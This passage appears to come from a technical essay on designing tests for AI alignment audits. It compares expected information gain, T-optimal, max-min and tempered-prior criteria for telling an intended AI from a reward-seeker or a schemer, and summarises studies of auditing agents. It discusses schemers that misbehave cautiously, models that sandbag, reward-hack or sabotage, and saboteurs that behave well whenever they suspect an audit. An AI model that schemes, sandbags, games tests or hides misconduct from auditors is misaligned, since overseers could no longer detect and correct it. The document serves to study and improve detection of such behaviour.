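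The five-level tree was much better than the six-level tree at separating the two planning depths that were hardest to tell apart, scoring 0.183 against 0.001 on a measure related to KL divergence. The six-level tree was more informative on average but almost useless for that pair, much as test A is useless for telling an obedient AI from a schemer.

In a second experiment, the players also differed in memory, which made six types. The smallest tree identified the simplest type perfectly. Dubey and colleagues take this as a sign that small environments can suffice for simple strategies, but the procedure probably made the same guess each time, and that guess was correct for one type. The smallest tree gave almost no information, and across all six types it was right one time in six, the same rate as guessing. The stopping rule above can look accurate in the same way, since it labels intended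 AIs correctly about 99% of the time without any evidence against the schemer hypothesis.

Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023) studied wrong priors in *Knowing what to know*. They point out that in adaptive testing, the experimenter uses the prior both to decide which results to collect and to interpret them. A vague prior may be a sensible starting point for interpreting results but still be a poor guide to which test will be informative.

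Their simulations compared adaptive testing with a fixed schedule of questions. One set estimated a student's ability from 31 questions of varying difficulty, with 1,000 simulated experiments for each combination of method and prior. Adaptive testing with a wrong prior ended with better estimates than the fixed schedule with the right prior. In a second set, 1,600 experiments on how fast people forget, adaptive testing again beat the fixed schedule for each kind of prior, although the fixed schedule with the right prior generally beat adaptive testing with some of the wrong ones. So when the task was to estimate a quantity within a known model, a wrong prior made the estimates somewhat worse, and adaptive testing helped to correct them.

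The results were different when the task was to choose between models. In 800 further experiments, Sloman and colleagues tested whether a simulated person's memory fades along a power curve or an exponential one. They always gave the two models a correct 50/50 prior, but deliberately used a wrong prior for each model's parameters, such as the forgetting rate. Belief moved towards the wrong model at first, and it moved further with adaptive testing than with the fixed schedule. The adaptive method chose the questions on which the two models seemed to disagree most, and the wrong parameter priors had distorted those disagreements.

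The running example behaves like the first kind of task, because each goal hypothesis makes one fixed prediction. Real goal hypotheses usually cover a range of AIs that behave differently. "Schemer" covers bold AIs that take the bait 90% of the time and cautious ones that take it 20% of the time. Suppose the AI is a cautious schemer, the tester considers only bold ones, and ten runs of test B produce two cases of misbehaviour. Under the tester's likelihoods, this moves the odds of intended against schemer from 35 to 1 to about 19 million to 1. Test B separates the hypotheses best under those likelihoods, but here it leaves the tester further from the truth than test A, which does not separate them at all and would have left the odds at 35 to 1.

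A tester who had split the schemer hypothesis into a bold and a cautious version would have done better. The probability of the bold version would fall sharply, while the odds of the cautious version against the intended goal would rise by a factor of about 1.6, which is weak evidence in the right direction.

Sloman and colleagues tried scoring questions by how much they would reveal about both the model and its parameters, and found no consistent advantage. They mention an earlier study of how people weigh present against future rewards, which used three quarters of each experiment to estimate the parameters before trying to choose a model. That works if there is enough time. They also recommend simulating the whole procedure beforehand on several populations that do not match the prior, to check whether it still identifies the correct model. These simulations take little compute and would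 have exposed the problem with the 95% stopping rule, because the procedure would not have identified any simulated schemer as a schemer.

### Hypotheses with no probability at all

A very small prior on a hypothesis delays testing it, but a prior of zero prevents the test permanently, because updating multiplies the prior by a likelihood, which leaves zero at zero. If a tester assigns schemers zero probability and the AI then takes the bait on test B a hundred times in a row, the tester will still split all probability between the intended goal and the reward-seeker in the original proportions, because both hypotheses make the same prediction for test B.

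An adaptive tester would never see those results anyway. With a prior of zero on schemers, test B's EIG is exactly zero, so the tester picks test A every round. By contrast, six good results are enough to offset a one-in-a-million prior. Statisticians call the advice to keep zeros out of a prior Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

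Leaving a hypothesis off the list has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero, but without anyone deciding to rule it out. Suppose the AI is erratic and misbehaves half the time on every test, and no listed hypothesis allows for this. Under the 95% stopping rule, the tester will conclude "intended" half the time and "reward-seeker" the other half, and will report 97% confidence either way. More testing does not help. After a hundred runs of test A, the numbers of good and bad results would typically differ by about ten, which puts the odds at billions to one in favour of either the intended goal or the reward-seeker, depending on chance.

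No scoring method can fix this, because every criterion, with or without a prior, only compares the hypotheses it is given. The tester needs to check separately whether any of them fits the results. That is easy here because each of the three hypotheses predicts misbehaviour on test A either 10% or 90% of the time, so a rate near 50% over a hundred runs rules out all three.

A growing literature covers how to design experiments when the models are somewhat wrong. Abdulsamad and colleagues argue that the experimenter has to guard against such errors both when forecasting data and when updating on it, and that earlier methods lacked a single principle for both. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) finds that a good design in this situation must also resemble the conditions in which people will use the conclusions, and must avoid magnifying the model's errors. This kind of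 advice would help more with the cautious schemer, whose behaviour differs from a listed prediction, than with a goal nobody has thought of.

Even work that aims at open-ended reasoning tends to start from a given list of hypotheses. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) simulate an agent that works out a puzzle's hidden rule by choosing the observations that best separate the candidate rules. They call the method a partial solution because it assumes that the agent already understands how the puzzle works, and the candidate rules follow from that understanding.

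### What auditors leave untested

People who audit AI models seldom write down a prior, but they do decide what to look for. In 2025 and 2026, some auditors named a possibility they had not tested, but few if any published a full list of the hypotheses they considered but did not test. The closest thing to such a list comes from research on automated auditors, where AI models investigate and researchers can read what the models tried.

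In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator look for these behaviours. In some runs, the investigator received summaries from Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents test scenarios for another. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. The investigator probed the model about a third as often when it had the summaries, and in half of the runs with summaries it spent its probes on hypotheses taken from them, such as self-preservation. It almost never raised self-preservation in runs without summaries.

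The summaries made investigators much better at finding some behaviours and much worse at finding others. Investigators without the summaries identified one hidden behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, compared with 37 for those who had them. For a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, the summaries raised the count from 17 to 41. Overall success fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. Much like a prior, the summaries moved a limited number of probes from some hypotheses to others. The resulting misses are visible only because the researchers had planted the behaviours and knew the answers.

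Sheshadri and colleagues also found that checking a hypothesis was easier than thinking of it. One tool showed investigators clear signs that a model was interested in the format of competitive programming problems. The hidden behaviour was writing code that passes only the given test cases, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

An auditor's existing beliefs can also crowd out other hypotheses. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, reports that an AI investigator uncovered a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. With pooling, a hypothesis that one investigator would drop may still be pursued by another.

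*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the fixation more clearly. It adapts a classic psychology task in which the player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and must discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. A player who suspects "even numbers going up" and proposes 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes", but would also hear "yes" if the rule were just "numbers going up", so the answer cannot tell the two hypotheses apart. Eleven language models often chose triples that fit their current guess, and the models that did so more tended to find the rule less often. Instructions to consider counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. These were mostly 2024 and 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Proposals that fit the current guess can still refute it when the true rule is narrower than the guess.

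Information given to an auditor beforehand can change the measurements as well as the choice of hypotheses. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had AI auditors use Petri to look for reward hacking, defined here as a coding model cheating on a task it cannot complete. When the auditors could read records of the model's past behaviour on a related benchmark, the average score for reward hacking rose in all four pairings of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the rise also appeared when the auditors saw only the benchmark's abstract. An outside codebase, supplied as inspiration for realistic scenarios, lowered the score in two pairings, once from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours studied, and the rise did not appear when the researchers framed reward hacking differently.

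Time limits have the same effect as an early stopping rule. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team looking for models that underperform on purpose ran out of time for tests that would probably have exposed one such model and helped to clear another that was not doing so.

Some research teams state which hypotheses their audits did not test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which the team had trained to sabotage the company's work. Working with an automated auditor, the researcher identified all five correctly and put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs. The team had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and it left concealed sabotage to future work. The audit is good evidence that its methods catch a model that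 sabotages openly, but the same methods might well clear a saboteur that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

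## T-optimality and max-min criteria, and what they assume instead of a prior

A tester who thinks there is a 2% chance that an AI is a schemer may stop before running the only test that could expose it. Some criteria for choosing tests don't use such probabilities. The tester specifies the hypotheses and what each predicts, then ranks test designs by how well they separate the hypotheses. The best known of these criteria is T-optimality, which the statisticians Atkinson and Fedorov proposed in 1975 for choosing between two regression models (formulas for how a measured response depends on experimental conditions).

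### Treating one model as true

Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, describe a calculation with three steps:

1. Fix one model as the truth, including the values of its parameters. This is the reference.
2. For a given design, find the version of the rival model that comes closest to the reference.
3. Choose the design for which that closest version is as far away as possible.

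In symbols, a design that gives condition x a share w(x) of the runs has the score

T(w) = min over θ of Σ w(x) × [η₁(x) − η₂(x, θ)]²

where η₁ is the reference's prediction and η₂ is the rival's prediction when its parameters are θ.

In *Optimal discrimination designs*, Dette and Titoff (2009) consider a case where the reference is the curve 1 + x + x³, for x between −1 and 1, and the rival is any straight line. The line that stays closest to the curve is 1 + 1.75x. The gap between them, x³ − 0.75x, is largest in absolute value, at 0.25, when x is −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. They prove that a T-optimal design takes measurements only where this gap is largest.

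The 2012 paper simulated one such design, with 8 measurements at each end and 16 at each of the two inner points, and compared it with the common practice of taking 12 at each of four evenly spaced points. When the cubic term had a coefficient of 1.5, a standard statistical test detected the departure from a straight line 64% of the time with the T-optimal design and 44% with the even one. With a coefficient of 2, the rates were 90% and 64%.

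Dette and Titoff show that a T-optimal design gives the usual likelihood ratio test its greatest chance of detecting small departures from the rival model. They also find that in many cases the design uses too few distinct conditions to estimate all the parameters of the larger model, so an experimenter may learn which model is right without being able to fit it.

When the measurement noise is normal and equally large everywhere, the squared gap is proportional to the KL divergence. For other kinds of result, such as whether the AI misbehaves, the tester uses the KL divergence instead of the squared gap. If there are several rivals, the tester scores a design by the distance to the closest one.

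### The choice of reference

In the running example each hypothesis makes one fixed prediction, so the second step only requires comparing the rivals. Suppose the tester takes the intended goal as the reference and gives test A a share a of the budget. The design separates the intended goal from the reward-seeker by 2.54 × a bits per run and from the schemer by 2.54 × (1 − a) bits per run. The smaller separation is largest when a is one half.

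If the reward-seeker is the reference, every split of the budget separates it from the schemer by 2.54 bits, so its closest rival is the intended goal. Only test A separates the reward-seeker from the intended goal, so test A gets the whole budget. By the same reasoning, test B gets the whole budget when the schemer is the reference.

| Reference | Share of test A | Share of test B | Distance from closest rival (bits per run) |
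|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.27 |
| Reward-seeker | 1 | 0 | 2.54 |
| Schemer | 0 | 1 | 2.54 |

These calculations use no probabilities, but the choice of reference determines the design. A tester who takes the reward-seeker as the reference never runs test B, so they cannot tell an obedient AI from a schemer. The tester with the 0.70/0.28/0.02 prior also assigns every run to test A if they score each test once by expected information gain (EIG).

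*Optimal discrimination designs for semi-parametric models* (2016) says T-optimality assumes a known null model, the hypothesis that a statistical test tries to reject. Some problems have an obvious null, such as "the drug has no effect". In an AI audit, a reasonable null is that the AI has its intended goal, since a developer usually wants to know whether any rival explanation survives. But *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models* (2013) points out that when neither model is a special case of the other, it is not clear which to treat as the null. Each choice gives a different criterion, and the two criteria can favour different designs.

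One remedy is to use each model in turn as the reference and add up the scores. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Melas and Guchenko, 2018) gives a version in which the experimenter weights each comparison by its importance. In the running example, suppose the tester gives a weight of 0.6 to the comparison of intended with reward-seeker, 0.4 to that of intended with schemer, and nothing to the third. Test A then scores 0.6 × 2.54 = 1.52 bits and test B scores 1.01. The sum is linear in the share of runs each test gets, so any mixture scores between these values and the best design gives every run to test A. A slight preference for one comparison therefore decides how the whole budget is spent.

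### A good reference with the wrong parameters

The reference model needs parameter values, and these can be wrong even if the model is right. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (Dette, Melas and Shpilev, 2013) shows how much this can matter, using two models of how a response rises with dose and then levels off. The Michaelis–Menten model gives zero response at zero dose, while the EMAX model, which is the reference, adds a baseline. The doses run from 1 to 2.

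When the baseline is −0.5 and the parameter that controls how quickly the curve levels off falls from 2 to 1, the share of measurements at the lowest dose rises from 4% to 62%. When the true baseline was −1, a design calculated for a baseline of −0.25 had an efficiency below 15% over more than half of the plotted range of the levelling-off parameter. Efficiency is the separation a design achieves divided by the best that any design could achieve. At 15% efficiency, an experimenter needs almost seven times as many measurements as with the best design to separate the models equally well.

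Dette and colleagues study two ways to guard against this. In the Bayesian version, the experimenter gives a prior over the reference's parameters and maximises the average of T under it. In the standardised max-min version, the experimenter gives only a range of possible values, calculates each design's efficiency at every value, and chooses the design whose lowest efficiency is highest. In the dose example, this design puts 41%, 20.5% and 38.5% of the measurements at three doses, and it did much better than the design with the wrong baseline.

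In a simpler case from the same paper, the experimenter's choice of range affects the two versions differently. The reference is a curve with a slope and a bend that can describe a U-shaped response, and the rival is a flat line. The best design depends on the ratio of slope to bend. If the ratio lies between −1 and 1, the Bayesian design that averages efficiency evenly over that range puts 39% of the measurements at the middle dose. Widening the range to between −3 and 3 cuts that share to 3%. The standardised max-min design puts 37.5% there in both cases.

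The wide-range Bayesian design has the higher average efficiency, but its efficiency is only 13% for a curve with no slope. The standardised design is at least 64% efficient on both ranges. An even prior is far from neutral here, because it spreads probability over whatever range the experimenter chose. The standardised design also depends on the range, but far less in this example.

Dette and colleagues regard the choice between the two versions as partly a matter of taste, but lean towards the Bayesian one when some parameter values are known to be more likely than others. They also cite a result that, under suitable conditions, a standardised max-min design is the Bayesian design for some prior, so it implicitly weights the parameter values even if the experimenter never states any weights.

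### The max-min criterion and its implicit weights

A tester can avoid naming a reference by using the max-min criterion, which means choosing the design that maximizes the smallest KL divergence between any two hypotheses. In the running example, the three pairs are separated by 2.54 × a, 2.54 × (1 − a) and 2.54 bits per run. An even split maximizes the smallest of these, and it is also the T-optimal design with the intended goal as the reference. The reward-seeker and the schemer are never the worst-separated pair, so only the intended goal's separation from each of them affects the choice.

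To see where the weights come from, let α(u) be the share of the budget that goes to test u, and D_j(u) the divergence of the intended goal from rival j on that test. Let β(j) be any weights on the rivals that sum to one. Then

min over j of Σ_u α(u) D_j(u) ≤ Σ_u Σ_j α(u) β(j) D_j(u) ≤ max over u of Σ_j β(j) D_j(u)

The first inequality holds because the smallest of several numbers cannot exceed their weighted average. The second holds because an average over tests cannot exceed the value for the best test. Any choice of weights on the rivals therefore gives an upper bound on the worst separation of every design.

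With a weight of one half on each rival, test A averages 0.5 × 2.54 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.27 bits, and so does test B. Therefore no design can guarantee more than 1.27 bits per run. The even split guarantees that much, so it is optimal.

If there are finitely many tests and rivals and no divergence is infinite, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some set of weights gives a ceiling that some design reaches, which closes the gap. Those weights are the implicit weights. *Fixed-horizon Active Hypothesis Testing* (Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra, 2019) describes the problem as a game in which one player chooses the shares of the tests, an opponent chooses the weights on the rivals, and the first player's payoff is the average separation.

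A max-min design thus also maximises an average criterion that uses its implicit weights. In the example, those weights leave tests A and B tied, so every split between them has the same average. The tester picks the even split because it is the only one that also maximises the worst-case value.

Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2020), in *Testing for Anomalies*, give a formula for systems in which each test can expose only one possible fault, as tests A and B do when the AI's good intentions are in question. If test u separates the fault-free system from its own fault by D_u, then

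share of test u = D* / D_u, where 1/D* = Σ 1/D_u

D* is the separation the design guarantees for every fault. Each test's share of the runs is inversely proportional to its strength, so the weakest test gets the most. The implicit weight on each fault equals the share of runs given to the test that exposes it.

### Why the implicit weights are not a prior

The weights of one half on the reward-seeker and one half on the schemer describe only how the design balances these two rivals if the intended goal is true. They don't imply that the tester finds the rivals equally probable. As a prior over all three hypotheses, they would give the intended goal a probability of zero, and a tester can use the design without believing that.

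The implicit weights also multiply a different quantity than prior probabilities do. Under EIG, a prior probability multiplies the divergence of a hypothesis's predictions from the mixture of all the predictions, while an implicit weight multiplies the divergence of the reference's predictions from those of one rival.

EIG and the implicit weights come closest to agreeing when the tester is nearly certain of the intended goal. Each rival's contribution to EIG is then roughly its prior times its divergence from the intended goal. If the two rivals are also equally probable, EIG scores tests A and B equally, just as the implicit weights do. In general, though, the implicit weights depend on the strength of the available tests, not on how plausible the rivals are. If someone invents a better test for schemers, the implicit weight on schemers falls, even though nobody has learned anything about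 how common schemers are.

The list of hypotheses takes the place of the prior. Suppose the tester adds eight far-fetched goals, each detectable only by its own test, and all ten tests are equally strong. The formula gives each test a tenth of the budget, so test A's share drops from 50% to 10%, and the guaranteed separation drops from 1.27 bits per run to 0.25. This happens because max-min counts every listed hypothesis fully, however implausible. A tester using EIG could give the same eight goals a tiny prior, which would hardly change the first choice of test.

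Under a max-min criterion, splitting a hypothesis in two is harmless if the same test exposes both halves equally well, because the worst separation stays the same. Under an even prior over the hypotheses, listing "schemer" twice would raise its total probability.

### The case for max-min when budgets are large

Max-min also has a justification that doesn't depend on caution. Kartik and colleagues consider a tester who has a fixed number of runs, N, and may either declare the system safe or decline to do so. The tester wants to minimize the chance of declaring an unsafe system safe, while clearing a safe system with a probability that approaches one as N grows. They prove that the lowest achievable chance of a false clearance shrinks roughly as 2^(−N × D*), where D* is the max-min separation in bits.

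In the example, D* is 1.27 bits when the AI has the intended goal, so once there are many runs, each additional one divides the chance of a false clearance by about 2.4. A design that uses only test A has a long-run rate of zero, because it never collects evidence against the schemer hypothesis.

The prior appears in the proof, but its effect shrinks as the number of runs, N, grows. Kartik and colleagues bound the average rise per run in the log-odds that the system is safe by D* plus a prior-dependent term divided by N. For the tester with the 0.70/0.28/0.02 prior, that term is 2.0 bits, so it adds 0.2 bits per run to the bound with ten runs and 0.002 with a thousand.

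The result goes back to Herman Chernoff, who in 1959 studied a tester who can choose each run after seeing the last. His paper, reprinted as Chernoff (1992), *Sequential Design of Experiments*, begins with a scientist who knows little at first and becomes more definite as data come in. At each step of Chernoff's procedure, the tester chooses the tests that best separate the hypothesis that currently looks most likely from its alternatives. This amounts to T-optimality with the currently most likely hypothesis as the reference. Albert (1961), *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, credits Chernoff with proving the procedure asymptotically optimal for a finite number of hypotheses, and extends the results to infinitely many.

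"Asymptotically optimal" has a specific meaning here. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, charge the tester one unit per run and L units for a wrong conclusion. As L grows, the relative difference between the procedure's expected cost and the lowest possible one goes to zero. The leading part of the cost is

Σ p_i × log₂ L / D*_i

where D*_i is the max-min separation of hypothesis i from its rivals. The prior p_i remains in this sum, but only to average over which hypothesis turns out to be true. It has no effect on the best shares of tests under each hypothesis. If a wrong conclusion costs as much as a thousand runs, this term comes to about 7.9 runs for an intended AI and 3.9 for a reward-seeker or a schemer.

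### Why the guarantee says little about ten runs

Few AI auditors have budgets large enough for the leading term to dominate. Naghshvar and Javidi's upper bound on the cost has a remainder that can grow as fast as (log L)^(3/4). Relative to the leading term, a remainder growing that fast shrinks only in proportion to 1/(log L)^(1/4), so raising L from a thousand to a billion would reduce its relative size by about a quarter.

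The extra term from the prior in Kartik and colleagues' bound can also be large when N is small. If the tester lowers the schemer's prior from 2% to one in a million, the term grows from 2 bits to about 9. Over ten runs, that adds up to about 0.9 bits per run, not much less than the 1.27 bits per run that max-min guarantees.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, measured the shortfall when placing simulated school students in achievement bands by choosing questions from the 268 in a US science assessment. For students whose ability was next to a boundary between bands, Chernoff's rule needed 2.6 to 4.0 times as many questions as the theoretical limit when the permitted error rate was 10%, and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many when it was 0.01%.

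The main cause was the cautious stopping rule, not the selection of questions. Actual error rates were at most a fifth of what the stopping rule permitted. Chernoff's rule was only 8% to 15% above the minimum for its actual error rates with two bands, and 9% to 31% above it with three. Some of that excess came from early wrong guesses about the student's ability.

The classical way to carry out the shares is to draw each test at random with the max-min probabilities, but both papers by Kartik and colleagues find that this can be inefficient when there are few runs. For equally strong tests, their 2020 paper proposes a fixed rule under which the tester always checks the fault least ruled out by the evidence so far, taking its prior into account. They prove that the rule comes within a logarithmic term of the best possible result. In a simulation with two tests and two possible results, it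 came very close to the theoretical limit.

In the running example, this rule means always testing whichever rival is currently more probable. For the tester with the 2% prior, it gives the same choices as adaptive testing by EIG. The efficient way to carry out a max-min design with few runs again depends on the prior.

### A policy with two phases

Chernoff's procedure has a weakness at the start, when the hypothesis that looks most likely may owe its position to the prior or to one misleading result. His proof also assumed that every test separates every pair of hypotheses, which neither test A nor test B does. Naghshvar and Javidi's policy has two phases:

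- Until one hypothesis reaches a threshold probability, which must be above one half, the tester draws tests with the max-min shares for all pairs.
- Once a hypothesis passes the threshold, the tester treats it as the reference and draws tests with the shares that best separate it from its closest rival.

Testing stops when the leading hypothesis reaches a probability of 1 − 1/L. The policy keeps Chernoff's guarantee and requires only that each pair of hypotheses has some test that separates them.

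In the running example, the first phase splits the runs evenly. If the intended goal passes the threshold, the split stays even. If the reward-seeker passes, all later runs go to test A, and if the schemer passes, they all go to test B.

The tester who stops at 95% confidence (L = 20) never ran test B on any AI when choosing tests by EIG. Under the two-phase policy, test B gets half of the early runs on average. But a quarter of the time, the first two runs both go to test A, and if both results are good, testing ends at 97% confidence without any run of test B. Alternating the tests would prevent this.

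Naghshvar and Javidi also criticise Chernoff for ignoring the number of hypotheses. His theory holds the list fixed while the penalty for error grows, so it does not address how to sort quickly through a long list. They propose a second policy for long lists, which separates each hypothesis from a mixture of its rivals under the worst-case probabilities for those rivals.

### When one test is weak

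The most serious problem with max-min comes from giving weaker tests larger shares of the budget. If schemers are cautious and take the bait only 20% of the time, a run of test B separates them from an intended AI by just 0.053 bits. By the formula, D* is then 0.052, so test B gets 98% of the budget and test A gets 2%.

With ten runs, rounding assigns all ten to test B. If the AI has the intended goal, the ten runs together produce an average of 0.53 bits of evidence against the schemer hypothesis, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.4. The tester learns nothing about whether the AI is a reward-seeker, although a single run of test A would have given 2.54 bits on that question.

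The standardised max-min criterion corrects this by dividing each separation by the largest that any design could achieve for that pair. The separation from the reward-seeker becomes (2.54 × a) / 2.54 = a, and the separation from the schemer becomes 1 − a, because the weakness of test B cancels out. The smaller of these two separations is largest at an even split, as it was when test B was strong.

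| Budget and criterion | Runs of A | Runs of B | Evidence against reward-seeker (bits) | Evidence against schemer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs, max-min | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 10 runs, standardised | 5 | 5 | 12.7 | 0.26 |
| 100 runs, max-min | 2 | 98 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 100 runs, standardised | 50 | 50 | 127 | 2.6 |

The standardised design is plainly better for ten runs but harder to defend for a hundred. With a hundred runs, it collects 127 bits of evidence against the reward-seeker, far more than anyone could use, but only 2.6 bits against the schemer, or odds of about 6 to 1. The max-min design reaches odds of about 36 to 1 against the schemer and 34 to 1 against the reward-seeker. When many runs are available, most should go to the weak test, because it needs so many to produce useful evidence.

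Neither criterion accounts for the size of the budget, since each gives only the share of runs for each test and counts the tenth run of a test as much as the first. EIG allows for diminishing returns. For example, an adaptive tester with the 2% prior, facing the same cautious schemer, would run test A three times and, if the AI behaved well each time, switch to test B for the fourth run.

The problem gets worse when a hypothesis covers a range of behaviour. One way to protect against a misleading result on test B is to list bold and cautious schemers separately. Under max-min, adding the cautious schemer sends 98% of the budget to test B, however unlikely that schemer is. T-optimality does the same if "schemer" covers every rate of taking the bait from 20% to 90%, because its second step always finds the schemer closest to an intended AI. If the range extends down to 10%, that schemer is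 indistinguishable from an intended AI. Every design then scores zero, so max-min cannot rank them, and standardising doesn't help because the best achievable separation is also zero. The tester has to decide how cautious a schemer is worth looking for, which is the kind of judgement a prior would otherwise express.

### The price of hedging

When the tester's prior is accurate, max-min yields less information on average than choosing tests by EIG. With the 0.70/0.28/0.02 prior and the original strong test B, a run from the even split has an average EIG of 0.24 bits, a little over half the 0.44 bits of a run of test A.

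That comparison overstates the loss from using max-min over several runs, since repeated runs of test A add less and less information. Ten runs divided evenly are worth 0.94 bits when scored jointly, and the best split is worth 0.95. A tester with ten runs and an accurate prior therefore loses almost nothing by using max-min.

The information lost by using a prior-free design depends heavily on how strong the tests are. When schemers take the bait only 20% of the time, a run of test A is still worth 0.44 bits to this tester, while a run drawn from the standardised design is worth 0.22 bits and one drawn from the max-min design about 0.01.

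## Flattened and tempered priors

Max-min criteria don't account for the size of the budget, and they give every listed hypothesis full weight, however far-fetched. Expected information gain (EIG) has neither fault, so a tester who worries about neglecting schemers may prefer to keep EIG and change only the prior. The usual method is to flatten the prior by moving it towards equal probabilities.

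### Uniform, mixed and tempered priors

A uniform prior gives each of K hypotheses a probability of 1/K, which discards all of the tester's opinions about which goals are likely. In the running example, each hypothesis gets one third, and tests A and B tie at 0.48 bits.

A mixed prior keeps some of those opinions:

q_i = (1 − λ) × p_i + λ/K

Here p_i is the original probability of hypothesis i and λ is the share of the prior that the tester spreads evenly. A tester who sets λ at 0.2 is roughly allowing a one-in-five chance that their opinions are worthless. No hypothesis can then fall below λ/K, which is 6.7% in the example. (A colleague's prior can take the place of the uniform one in the same formula.)

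A tempered prior raises each probability to a power τ between 0 and 1 and rescales:

q_i = p_i^τ / Σ p_j^τ

At τ = 0.5, the tester takes the square root of each prior probability and divides it by the sum of the square roots. For priors of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, the square roots are 0.837, 0.529 and 0.141, which sum to 1.507, so the tempered priors are about 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09. Tempering the likelihood, as in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026), is a different operation that makes each result count for less.

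| Prior used to choose tests | Intended | Reward-seeker | Schemer | EIG of test A | EIG of test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Mixed, λ = 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Tempered, τ = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Mixing and tempering affect extreme priors differently, though they look alike in the table. If the tester had given schemers a prior of one in a million, the mixed prior would still give them 6.7%, while the tempered prior would give them 0.07%. A prior of zero stays at zero under tempering, because zero to any positive power is zero, so only mixing gives weight to a listed hypothesis the tester has ruled out. Neither method gives weight to a hypothesis that is missing from the list.

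### When flattening changes the chosen test

Neither mixing nor tempering changes which of two hypotheses is more probable. Tests A and B are equally strong, so the one that singles out the more probable rival always scores higher. The scores for A and B change from 0.44 and 0.05 to 0.49 and 0.20, which narrows the gap, but test A is still run first.

Tempering the prior can change which test ranks first when the tests differ in strength. Suppose reward-seekers half disbelieve the honest test and misbehave on it only 40% of the time. Under the original prior, test A still scores higher, with 0.08 bits to test B's 0.05. Under the tempered prior, test B scores higher, with 0.20 bits to test A's 0.09. Test A ranked first under the original prior only because the tester thought its target more probable, and tempering shrinks that advantage.

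Flattening also affects later runs. An adaptive tester switches to test B once good results on test A have made the reward-seeker less probable than the schemer. Tempering shrinks the log-odds between the two by the factor τ, so it reduces the number of good results needed by about the same factor. The tester with the 2% prior needs one instead of two, and a tester who gives schemers a prior probability of one in a million needs three instead of six. With λ = 0.2, the mixed prior never requires more than two, whatever the original prior was. If the tester must fix the whole batch in advance, tempering makes test B worth including in a batch of three runs, whereas under the original prior it wasn't worth including in any batch smaller than five.

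### A flat prior depends on the list

Suppose the tester notices that schemers could want different things and replaces "schemer" with three sub-goals, all of which predict the same behaviour on both tests. With equal probability on each of the five hypotheses, the schemers now total 60% and the reward-seeker is at 20%. Test B scores 0.51 bits and test A scores 0.36. If the tester had split the reward-seeker instead, the scores would be swapped, even though neither split adds any evidence about the AI.

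An ordinary prior avoids this, because a tester who splits a hypothesis can divide its 2% among the parts and leave both scores unchanged. The mixed and tempered priors avoid it only partly. With λ = 0.2, the split raises the schemers' combined share from 8% to 14%. At τ = 0.5, splitting a hypothesis into m equal parts multiplies its combined weight by √m before rescaling. If a tester listed fifteen kinds of schemer, tempering would then put test B ahead.

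The list of candidate goals also determines what a flat prior implies about other questions. Equal weight on five goals implies an 80% probability that the AI does not have the intended one, which few testers would call neutral. Clarke and Wasserman's *Information Tradeoff* describes the general problem that a prior can be noninformative about one quantity only by being informative about another.

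Statisticians who screen many possible causes at once meet the same problem in a sharper form. With k candidate factors there are 2^k models, one for each combination of factors that might matter. For five factors, a flat prior over the 32 models puts 63% of the probability on models with two or three active factors and only 3% on the model with none, simply because there are more ways to choose two or three. Consonni and Deldossi (2014), in *Objective Bayesian Model Discrimination in Follow-up Experimental Designs*, correct for this. They treat the chance that any one factor is active as unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Averaging over it gives a model with f active factors the prior probability

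f! × (k − f)! / (k + 1)!

This prior divides the probability equally among the possible numbers of active factors, then each share equally among the models with that number. With five factors, the model with no active factors gets one sixth.

They tried the correction on a chemical reactor experiment for which all 32 combinations had already been run. They took eight runs as the starting data and used Box and Hill's criterion to choose four more from 52,360 possible sets. When the models allowed interactions between pairs of factors, the corrected method and an older one agreed on only one of the four runs. After the extra runs, the leading model, which also fits the full record, had a probability of 86% under the corrected method and 73% under the older one. When the models also allowed three-way interactions, both methods chose the same runs, after which the corrected method ranked "no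 active factors" first. The corrected method also changed the priors on the sizes of the effects, so the differences can't be attributed to the correction alone.

In the running example, the same idea would give one third of the prior to each family of goals and divide the schemers' third among the three sub-goals. The tests then tie at 0.48 bits again, however finely the tester splits any family. But the tester still has to decide what counts as a family, and someone who counts five families will get a different answer from someone who counts three.

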